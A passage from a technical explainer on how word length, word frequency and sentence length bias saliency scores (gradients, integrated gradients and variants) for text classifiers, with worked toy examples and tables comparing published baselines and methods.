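# Length and frequency biases in word saliency scores for text classifiers, and their correction

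## Word saliency scores and the two places where a bias can arise

A word saliency score, or attribution, is a number that expresses how much one word of a text influenced a model's output. Developers compute these scores for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into classes such as positive and negative film reviews. They usually show the scores as a heat map of the text, with stronger colour behind higher-scoring words, and often use them to look for faults in the model. For example, sentiment classifiers can learn to ignore most of a review once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites this as the sort of fault that saliency scores should expose.

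Saliency scores can mislead in two ways. A score may vary with a word's length, frequency or position for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decision. Or the score may be accurate, but a person looking at the heat map may misjudge the word's importance because the word is long or rare, or appears in a short sentence.

### From a review to a score

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example review "the movie is fascinating". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Each word here is one token, but a word outside the tokenizer's vocabulary is split into several subword pieces. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector learned in training that represents the token at the model's input. The remaining layers turn the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a single number $f(x)$, the logit for the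 class in question, here "positive". A sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1.

Words are discrete, but embeddings are continuous, so one can ask how the logit would change if an embedding moved a little. The answer is the gradient:

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

It has one component for every dimension of the embedding. A plain gradient score reduces these components to one number per token, for example by taking their length as a vector (the L2 norm), $s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2$. Other researchers add up the absolute values or take the mean. Gradient times input instead multiplies the gradient by the embedding, component by component, and adds up the products:

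$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i$$

The result carries a sign, so a word can count for the class or against it.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between the two scores with an investment example. Suppose capital after ten years equals 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The gradient is 1.05 for A and 10 for B, which is the right guide for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B, then A accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and B for only 10,000, so the ranking reverses. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the product of gradient and input measures contribution in the case at hand. Contribution is usually what people want to know about when they ask why a classifier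 labeled a review positive.

Both scores look at the gradient in one place only, the actual input, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), collects gradients along a path. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for absent information, and it moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text:

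$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance from the baseline to the token's embedding. In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, as it should be. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent. For text, they recommend zero vectors as the baseline. Others use padding or mask tokens, and the choice affects frequent and rare words differently.

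These methods can give very different scores for the same text. Bastings and colleagues show a film review scored for one classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input and a middling one from IG. This disagreement doesn't prove bias, since the methods measure different things, but it does mean that a word's saliency is defined only for a given method.

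### Completeness, checked by hand

IG has a property that the gradient and gradient times input lack in general. Its scores add up to the model's output on the text minus its output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness and advise developers to check it after every computation and to add steps if the sum is wrong.

A small linear model shows how it works. The classifier first drops "the" and "is". Older language systems often benefited from discarding such very frequent words, according to the survey of earlier work in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, a brain-imaging study. The two remaining words are "movie", with the embedding (0.5, 0.8), and "fascinating", with the embedding (1.5, 0.4). Each word contributes twice its first component minus its second, and the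 logit is the sum of these contributions plus a constant of −0.3. "Movie" contributes 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and "fascinating" contributes 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6, so the logit is 2.5. With both embeddings at zero, the logit is −0.3, so the scores have to account for the difference, 2.5 − (−0.3) = 2.8.

| Method | "movie" | "fascinating" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
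| IG, zero baseline | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The gradient is the same for both words, because this model is equally sensitive to both and they differ only in their embeddings. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows that for any linear function, IG is the weight times the difference between input and baseline, because the average gradient is the weight. With a zero baseline, as here, IG therefore equals gradient times input. Few real classifiers are this simple, but Ancona and colleagues found a very shallow network for film reviews that came close, and all the methods they compared gave practically the same scores on it.

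For a given baseline, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not how it is divided among the inputs. With the baseline moved to (0.5, 0.5) for both words, IG returns −0.3 for "movie" and 2.1 for "fascinating". These scores still satisfy completeness, since their sum, 1.8, equals the model's output on the input minus its output on the new baseline (2.5 − 0.7). But "movie" has changed from weak evidence for a positive review to weak evidence against one. Methods can also divide the same sum differently. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to the input of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

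### From the model to the reader

Readers never see the gradient itself. It goes through several conversions before they form an opinion of a word, and the word's properties can affect each conversion.

| Step | What happens | What can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Software computes one derivative per embedding dimension | Position, through the way the model encodes word order; frequency, through what training did to the token |
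| One number per token | A norm, or a product with the embedding or its distance from the baseline | Frequency, through the size and place of the embedding |
| One number per word | A sum, mean or maximum over subword pieces | Length and frequency, as long and rare words tend to have more pieces |
| Normalization | Division by the text's largest score or by its total | Sentence length, as more words compete for the top score or share the total |
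| Colour | The score sets the saturation of a box behind the word | Word length, as a longer word gets a wider box |
| Judgement | A person decides how important the word was | Any visible property of the word, and the person's own view of the review |

In the toy example, the raw scores that IG returns are 0.2 for "movie" and 2.6 for "fascinating". Dividing both by the larger gives 0.08 and 1, so "movie" gets a barely visible tint and "fascinating" the full colour. In a font with equal letter widths, the eleven letters of "fascinating" also fill a box more than twice as wide as the five of "movie", a difference that reflects only word length. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked people to rate how important single words had been to a model, and found that word length shifted the ratings even though the colours displayed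 the scores directly.

### Bias in the score, bias in the reading

A fault that arises up to and including normalization is a *bias in the score*, meaning that the score depends systematically on a word property in a way that does not reflect the model's use of the word. Researchers can detect it by comparing scores with what the model did, without showing anyone a heat map. A fault that arises from the colouring step onward is a *bias in the reading*, meaning a systematic gap between the importance that a score communicates and the importance that a reader perceives. Detecting it requires human participants, but the model hardly matters, and in two of their three studies Schuff and colleagues used random scores instead of a model. If ratings rise with word length when the scores are random, the attribution method cannot be the cause. Schuff and colleagues add in a footnote that even an entirely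 faithful attribution would leave room for such misreadings.

Normalization is a borderline case. After dividing by the largest score in a text, a score of 1 means only "highest in this text", and it is correct if everyone understands it that way. A reader who assumes that the darkest words in two reviews are equally influential is misinterpreting the scores.

"Bias in the score" has a narrower meaning here than "bias" has in the literature. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) use "lexical bias" for a method's systematic preference for particular words or punctuation marks, and "position bias" for its preference for particular places in the text. They trace both to the attribution method, the type of model, and the random seed that sets the model's starting weights. The definition used here excludes the model's contribution, because a high score for a full stop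 is accurate if the classifier really has come to rely on full stops.

The two situations can look identical from the outside. Kamp and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which a method scores "the" above "great" in a film review. Either the model relies on "the", or the method has failed to detect that the model relies on "great". Sundararajan and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for an empirical test of attribution methods. Every test they could think of could not separate faults in the method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead.

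### Why a correlation with word length proves neither

A plot of saliency scores against word length can show a strong correlation even when there is no bias. In the toy classifier, the discarded words "the" and "is" contributed nothing, so their scores are 0. The four words of the review have 3, 5, 2 and 11 letters, and their scores are 0, 0.2, 0 and 2.6, which gives a correlation of 0.97 between length and score. But every score is correct by construction and no reader has seen any of them, so bias has not arisen in either place.

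The pattern extends beyond these four words. Frequent words tend to be short, where a word's frequency is its number of occurrences in a large reference corpus divided by the size of the corpus. Linguists call this Zipf's law of abbreviation. Levshina (2022), in *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, illustrates it by contrasting "it", "go" and "nice" with "entity", "locomote" and "agreeable", and reports that earlier research found the negative correlation in all 986 languages it examined. The law also holds for speech, with length measured as duration, in the 46 languages studied in *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023).

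The most frequent words are largely function words such as "the" and "is", which carry little meaning. Words that express a verdict on a film are content words, which are on average rarer and longer. So a good classifier will use long, rare words more than short, common ones, and an accurate attribution method will give them higher scores. Sentence length is also related to word frequency. In *Less is more in language production*, a study of aphasia, the 34 healthy speakers in the control group used rarer words in shorter sentences, a trend that levelled off at sentences of about eleven words.

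A flat plot does not rule out bias either, because the model could rely on long words while the method wrongly favours short ones, and the two effects would cancel. Controlling for frequency helps somewhat, but the analysis mainly needs to control for the model's use of each word, which is the unknown quantity the scores were supposed to estimate. A convincing test has to fix that quantity by other means, either by using a model whose workings are known, as above, or by training one on random labels, so that no word or position should get a high score. To test for bias in how people read the scores, the experimenter has to hold the score constant and vary the word.

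### Faithfulness, and what a correction is for

Agreement between an explanation and the model is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

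In one of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. A correction that simply lowered the scores of short, frequent words would benefit from the same effect. It would make the heat maps look better for almost any review, whether or not the classifier had used those words.

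Measuring faithfulness requires independent evidence of what the model used. A common test is to erase the highest-scoring words and check whether the decision changes, but erasure produces unnatural text, and the output may change for that reason alone. Bastings and colleagues instead inserted special tokens into some of the training texts and let those tokens determine the label. The resulting classifiers labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while classifiers trained without the modified examples did no better than chance on the same texts, so the first group must have relied on the tokens.

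In a test on short film reviews that each contained one planted token, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked that token first in 99 per cent of cases for BERT. The mean of the same gradient did so in about 41 per cent, and gradient times input in 29 per cent. For an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient times input ranked the token first every time. Each figure comes from one training run, and a planted token is a cruder cue than anything in an ordinary review. Still, the gap between the norm and the mean comes entirely from the step that reduces the gradient vector to one number, and many users of saliency software leave that step at its default setting.

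Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to state which property they are evaluating, and anyone who corrects scores for bias should likewise state what the correction is for. If the aim is to reflect what the model used, erasure or planted tokens are the right kind of test. If the aim is to correct what readers perceive, the test is whether their ratings come closer to the scores. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a method gives long words scores that are too high, and readers underestimate those scores by about the same amount. The errors cancel, so the heat map leaves roughly the right impression, and correcting only the method would make that impression worse.

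Schuff and colleagues propose correcting for readers' perception by adjusting the displayed scores according to estimates of how much people over- or under-perceive each word. If people overrated "fascinating", such a correction might lower its colour from 1 to 0.85. That could well be the better colour to show, but it would be wrong as an attribution. 85 per cent of 2.6 is 2.21, and adding the 0.2 for "movie" gives a total of 2.41, whereas the model's output changed by 2.8.

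## How a word's frequency enters the score through its embedding and the baseline

A word's frequency can affect its saliency score even though no saliency formula includes frequency. Language models learn different kinds of embeddings for frequent and rare words, and these embeddings enter the score directly. Gradient times input multiplies a gradient by the word's embedding, and IG multiplies a gradient by the difference between the embedding and a baseline.

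### Longer offsets and higher scores

The IG score of a token is the dot product of its offset, the vector from the baseline to its embedding, and the average gradient $\bar g_i$. It therefore equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$s_i = \lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert \cdot \lVert \bar g_i \rVert \cdot \cos\theta_i$$

Gradient times input uses the same formula, with a baseline of zero and the gradient at the actual input instead of the average gradient. If two words have the same gradient and the same angle between gradient and offset, the word with the longer offset gets the score of larger magnitude.

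Suppose a linear classifier sums each word embedding's dot product with the weight vector (1, 0). "Good" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), of length 1.0, and "superb" has (0.9, 1.2), of length 1.5. The two embeddings point in the same direction, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with the weight vector. The gradient is (1, 0) for both words, so its L2 norm scores both 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input both score "good" 0.6 and "superb" 0.9.

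If the baseline moves to (0.5, 0), which scores 0.5, IG gives 0.1 to "good" and 0.4 to "superb". The gap is still 0.3, because in this model a shared baseline subtracts the same amount from every word. But in a heat map that divides each score by the largest, "good" drops from 0.67 to 0.25 of the full colour. With a baseline that scores 0.8, "good" gets −0.2 and "superb" gets 0.1, so software that ranks words by absolute value would put "good" first.

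### When the extra length is a bias

In the linear model, the higher score for "superb" is correct. Replacing a zero vector with "superb" raises the output by 0.9, compared with 0.6 for "good". The score depends on embedding length because the model's output does, so this is not a bias in the score as defined above.

Real classifiers need not behave like this. BERT adds a position vector to each embedding and rescales the sum before its first layer, which removes much of the difference in length. In the extreme case, a model divides every embedding by its own length before applying the weights, so "good" and "superb" contribute 0.6 each. IG gives the two words equal scores from any shared non-zero baseline, because completeness holds for each word separately when words do not interact. The L2 norm of the plain gradient, however, is 0.8 for "good" and 0.53 for "superb", because a small step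 of fixed size turns a short vector further than a long one. This is a real bias in the score, since the model uses the words identically but the method gives the shorter embedding a higher score. Gradient times input gives zero for both words.

IG no longer offers this protection when words interact. If the classifier returned the smaller of the two linear contributions, as in the earlier example with inputs 1 and 3, "good" would get the whole 0.6 and "superb" would get nothing. So a longer embedding can also reduce a word's score to zero.

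The protection also depends on an accurate integral. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, checked completeness for BERT and RoBERTa on samples of 100 texts. With a large BERT model that classified news articles, more than 60 texts came within 5 per cent of the correct total in 100 steps or fewer, and 98 within 1,000. But some texts were off by more than 700 per cent even at 5,000 steps. The errors were concentrated on certain tokens, which a reader of the heat map would mistake for strong evidence.

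### Embedding length and word frequency

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the zero baseline for text by claiming, without offering measurements, that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms. They reasoned that, in the limit, a zero vector therefore represents no importance.

Static embeddings assign one fixed vector to each word or word sense, whatever the context, and the length of that vector may reflect frequency. *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) reports a linear relationship between the length, or norm, of a sense's vector and the logarithm of the sense's frequency. The norm alone was a surprisingly good feature for predicting which sense of a word is the most common. Word vectors made by averaging BERT's outputs over a corpus did not follow the same linear relationship.

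IG on a transformer computes its offsets from the vectors in the model's input table. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured BERT's word embeddings in four bands of frequency rank, counted on Wikipedia. These are the vectors IG uses, because BERT looks up its input in the same table it uses to predict masked words.

| Frequency rank | Mean length of embedding | Mean distance to 3 nearest embeddings |
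|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Above 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Embeddings in the rarest band are about one and a half times as long as those in the most frequent band, the same ratio as between "superb" and "good" in the toy example. Even the rarest band contains only moderately rare words, since BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and the tokenizer splits anything rarer into pieces. Li and colleagues connect the pattern with an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions, the optimal embedding of a token that never occurs can lie extremely far from the origin. They also describe how training pushes a word's embedding away from the contexts of other words and pulls it towards its own contexts, a pull that rare words get very little of.

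These figures only partly support the claim about unimportant words. "The" and "is" have short embeddings and seldom determine whether a review is positive or negative. But embedding length follows word frequency, which is a poor guide to importance in a particular task. "Not" and "good" are common words that often determine a review's sentiment, while an actor's unusual surname rarely does. BERT also learns most of its embedding lengths in pre-training on general text, before it is fine-tuned to classify reviews.

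Evidence from the later layers, where a word's vector depends on its context, is less consistent. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites an earlier study that found a negative correlation between word frequency and the norm of BERT's vectors, in line with the table. But *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021), using Wikipedia sentences in English, Spanish and Arabic, found that in multilingual BERT rare words lie near the origin and frequent words far from it. If multilingual BERT's input table has the same layout, a zero baseline would give frequent words the longer offsets. Correcting for frequency therefore requires measuring its effect in the model being used.

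Frequency can also affect a word's score through the direction of its embedding, not only its length. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) examined the output embeddings of GPT-2, a model that generates text, and found that the dot product of each embedding with one fixed vector, a bias term near the end of the network, correlates well with word frequency. GPT-2 also uses these embeddings at its input. If a classifier's gradient points partly along that vector, frequency affects the score through the angle between the gradient and the embedding, even for words whose embeddings have equal length.

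Evidence from inside BERT gives some support to the earlier point that a good model may itself rely less on frequent words. An attention layer updates each token with a weighted sum of vectors derived from all the tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of those vectors before weighting, on 992 Wikipedia passages fed to BERT. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the vector's length. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlation was still 0.69. The attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of very frequent words by shortening their vectors. They studied pre-trained BERT and vectors inside the network, so the result does not directly apply to the input embeddings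 of a review classifier. It does mean that a correction that removed all dependence on frequency from the scores would probably remove some true information.

### Zero, padding and mask baselines

If the embeddings of rare words lie further from the origin, a zero baseline is closer to frequent words than to rare ones. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues could use a black image as the baseline, since it naturally represents the absence of signal and is also a valid input. They acknowledge that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input to a language model.

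Many researchers instead use the padding token, which fills up short texts to a standard length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's embedding is untrained, so it may lie very close to some words and far from others. A word close to it would then get a low score by accident. He recommends the mask token, which replaces random words during pre-training and so should ideally be equally close to every word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also recommend the mask token, but they suspect that the padding embedding does change in training. They prefer the mask partly because the model's output on it is closer to zero for all but the shortest texts.

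Neither argument includes measured distances between the baseline and the words. Masking during pre-training shapes how the network responds to the mask token, but it does not require the token's vector to be equally far from every word. Suppose the mask vector had length 1 and were at right angles to both a frequent word of length 0.95 and a rare word of length 1.45. Their distances from the mask vector would be 1.38 and 1.76, a ratio of 1.28, compared with 1.53 from a zero baseline. The mask baseline would therefore reduce the difference, but the rare word would still be farther away.

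The existing comparisons use erasure tests, which do not measure the effect of word frequency. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highest-scoring words, usually the top 20 per cent, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. The *log-odds* score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old after replacing the top words with a filler token, so more negative is better.

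Enguehard tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three collections of film reviews. SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes consist of single sentences, while IMDB has full reviews. Switching IG from the padding to the mask baseline raised comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On SST2 it rose from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT and from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT. The log-odds figures also improved, but they are less reliable for comparing baselines. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST2 changed from −0.454 in the padding runs to −0.263 in the mask runs, while its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092. The log-odds probably changed because the filler token in the test changed together with the baseline.

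Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) got the reverse result in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They used BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They compared four baselines (zero, padding, mask and the mean of all input embeddings) on COVID-19 tweets, film reviews, women's accounts of verbal aggression, and tweets of at most five words. The differences in comprehensiveness and sufficiency were small, but the mask baseline was consistently the worst. The other three were practically equal, and the researchers chose the zero baseline mainly because the model's output on it stayed closest to zero.

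RoBERTa was also among Enguehard's models, so the type of model cannot explain the disagreement, but the task might. An agency rating has a natural zero, for a text that expresses neither high nor low agency, while a classifier that must choose between positive and negative has no such neutral point. Aghababaei and colleagues also ranked words by absolute value, so a baseline that turns weak positive scores into negative ones can change the ranking, as it did for "good" and "superb". No baseline has proved best across tasks. Makino and colleagues, who call the choice an ongoing discussion, used yet another baseline, the vector for which the model's output is closest to uniform over the classes.

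A more radical solution is to train the model so that a masked word is ordinary input. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked tokens in text, with anything from none to all of the tokens masked. In the company's report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are usually unlike anything in a model's training data, the same objection that applies to erasure tests. Because Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, Guide Labs defines a token's score as the output logit on the full text minus the logit with that token masked. Unlike IG, this score involves no gradient or offset, and the length of an embedding matters only as far as it changes the output.

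Frequency could still affect the score through predictability. A model trained to fill gaps can often predict a missing "the" from its neighbours, so masking it would change little, while an unusual adjective is harder to restore. Whether the low score for "the" is a bias depends on whether the user wants to know which words the model needed or which it used, since it may have used "the" without needing it.

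### Three variants of IG

Researchers have proposed at least three versions of IG for text. Each changes the path or the baseline, and therefore the quantities the formula multiplies.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, start from the fact that a straight line through embedding space passes through points that may be far from any real word. The model never learned to process such points, so its gradients there may be meaningless. Discretized IG moves from the word to a padding baseline in hops between real words:

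1. For the current word, look up its nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One rule takes the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in step 3; an alternative takes the neighbour with the most dimensions already lying between the word and the baseline.
3. Adjust the anchor. Dimensions that lie between the word and the baseline stay as they are, and each of the others gets the word's value moved a small fraction of the way to the baseline. The result is one point on the path.
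4. Make the anchor the current word and repeat until the path has the desired number of points.
5. At each point multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

The adjustment keeps the path from doubling back in any dimension. Sanyal and Ren report better results than IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on IMDB. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. People also ranked the method's highlights above IG's, which is evidence more of plausibility than of faithfulness. Choosing anchors carefully may matter less than expected. On IMDB, DistilBERT's log-odds improved from −0.446 with IG to −0.834 with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and only slightly further, to −0.878, with the best rule. The correlation between closeness to real words and log-odds averaged 0.32 but ranged from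 −0.68 to 1.00 across combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard sees a different fault in ordinary IG. It moves all the words towards the baseline at once, so the intermediate points can amount to a sentence with another meaning. Sequential IG keeps the whole sentence fixed except for one word, moves that word in a straight line from the mask token to its true embedding, and repeats this for every word. It then normalizes the scores over the text. Before normalization, each word satisfies a completeness property of its own:

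$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the path, so with an exact integral, Sequential IG gives the change in output when the word is masked, which is also the definition that Madsen and colleagues use. One extra run of the model per word would produce this number without gradients, whereas Enguehard's version took about five days to score 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card. Because Sequential IG treats words separately, its scores no longer add up to the difference in output between the text and a fully masked text.

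Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of nine combinations with the mask baseline and in all nine with padding. But by the equation, Sequential IG ranks words by the effect of removing each one, and comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the top-ranked words, so the metric favors Sequential IG. Aghababaei and colleagues found much less benefit on BERTAgent with a zero baseline, where Sequential IG beat IG only in comprehensiveness and only on texts of up to about ten tokens. It also took 4.66 seconds per text, about ten times as long as IG's 0.45.

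Uniform Discretized IG, from Sinha Roy and Kundu, places equally spaced points on the straight line from the mask token to the word, looks up the nearest real words around each point, and then chooses and adjusts an anchor with the rules of Discretized IG. This keeps the path from wandering, which Sinha Roy and Kundu regard as a weakness of the earlier method. For BERT on SST2, the median completeness error fell from 44 per cent to 26 per cent, still well above the 5 per cent that users of IG usually aim for. The method took six times as long as IG with the same number of steps.

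Their results against IG look strong, but the IG figures for SST2 are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. The comparison therefore changes the path and the baseline together. Putting the published SST2 figures for comprehensiveness side by side helps to separate them:

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | BERT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | 0.248 | 0.237 | Sanyal and Ren |
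| Discretized IG | Padding | 0.310 | 0.292 | Sanyal and Ren |
| IG | Mask | 0.445 | 0.345 | Enguehard |
| Discretized IG | Mask | 0.384 | 0.287 | Enguehard |
| Uniform Discretized IG | Mask | 0.389 | 0.293 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
| Sequential IG | Padding | 0.466 | 0.393 | Enguehard |
| Sequential IG | Mask | 0.473 | 0.392 | Enguehard |

The rows come from separate papers, but all three groups used the same set-up, and Enguehard's own padding figures for IG (0.251 and 0.235) nearly match those in the top row. With the mask baseline, ordinary IG does better than either discretized method, which are almost level with each other. Most of the advantage that Sinha Roy and Kundu found over IG probably came from the mask. In Enguehard's runs, IG overtook Discretized IG on nearly every measure once both used the mask, which he takes as evidence against the idea that intermediate points must be close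 to real words.

### The missing test of frequency

None of the three evaluations measured whether scores depend on word frequency. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds are averages over whole texts, so a method could improve on all of them while scoring rare words no better than before, or worse.

The formulas allow some guesses about the effect of frequency. In both discretized methods, the steps along the path add up to the full distance from baseline to word, so a rare word's longer offset remains and only the gradients along the way change. Those gradients may be less reliable for rare words, because the nearest real words are further away (1.30 on average in BERT's rarest band, compared with 0.77 in its most frequent). Sequential IG removes the offset's length from the result, but frequency may still affect how the model responds to a gap, including how well it can guess the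 missing word.

A simple, direct test would be to collect pairs of words, one frequent and one rare, whose removal changes a classifier's output by the same amount, and compare their IG scores under each baseline. If the rare words scored higher than the frequent ones with a zero baseline but the same with a mask baseline, that would support the argument for the mask far better than an average over reviews. Because the test assumes that removing a word shows how much the model used it, it would need a second check on a classifier whose cues the experimenter had planted.

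## How word length and sentence length enter the score

For each token, IG on a standard BERT model returns 768 numbers, one per embedding dimension, and a long word may consist of several tokens. Before software can colour a word, it therefore has to combine the numbers within each token and then combine the results across the word's tokens. Developers choose a rule for each step, and the second rule largely determines whether words with many tokens get high or low scores.

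### From embedding dimensions to tokens

The usual rules are the sum, the mean and the L2 norm. The toy classifier for "the movie is fascinating" shows how they differ. The two embedding dimensions contribute 1.0 and −0.8 for "movie", and 3.0 and −0.4 for "fascinating".

| Rule | "movie" | "fascinating" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| L2 norm | 1.28 | 3.03 | 4.31 |

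The sum gives each word's contribution, and its total of 2.8 satisfies completeness. The mean divides every score by the same number of dimensions, so it rescales the scores without changing their ranking. The norm raises "movie" from 8 to 42 per cent of the score of "fascinating", because the 1.0 and the −0.8 no longer cancel. It also discards the sign, so it doesn't distinguish words that count against the class from words that count for it.

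On large networks, however, the norm has done better in tests. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared it with the mean on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, the same sentences in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, and measured the rank correlation between the scores of the English words and those of their translations. Where "8pm" corresponded to "20 Uhr" in German, they added the scores of "20" and "Uhr". They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, and that a translation is a similar input that is also natural, unlike a text with words erased.

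| Method | Cross-lingual correlation, mean | Cross-lingual correlation, L2 | Comprehensiveness, mean | Comprehensiveness, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| IG | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The two rules give practically the same result with the absolute gradient, which has no negative values to cancel. The damage therefore seems to come from cancellation between dimensions. The planted-token test described earlier fits this explanation, since the mean of the signed gradient did far worse there than its norm. But IG satisfies completeness only if positive and negative values can cancel, so the rule whose scores agree best across translations does not satisfy it.

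The erasure test hardly separates the rules. Comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.01 across all the methods, compared with 0.25 for the cross-lingual correlation. Zaman and Belinkov attribute this to noise from unnatural, partly erased texts. Word frequency can inflate their own measure, the cross-lingual correlation. A rare English word usually has a rare translation, so a score that depended on rarity alone would also agree across languages. The norm of gradient times input grows with the length of the embedding, which in BERT varies with word frequency. Some of the 0.72 correlation could therefore come from a bias in the score that both languages share.

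### From subword pieces to words

A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of character strings that are frequent in some corpus, so word frequency determines splitting more directly than word length does. Long words tend to have more pieces mainly because they tend to be rare. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) gives examples in which BERT's tokenizer keeps "accordion" whole but splits the shorter "loafing" into two pieces and "tomfoolery" into four. In the paper's dataset of word pairs, built to compare split and unsplit words, the words in pairs where BERT splits both are typically 80 to 160 times rarer than those in pairs where it splits neither.

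Suppose a film review contains "great", a single piece with a score of 0.30, and "tomfoolery", whose four pieces score 0.10 each.

| Rule | "great" | "tomfoolery" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The sum ranks "tomfoolery" first, and the other two rules rank it last. Here the mean no longer just rescales the sum. It can change the ranking, because it divides by the number of pieces, which varies from word to word.

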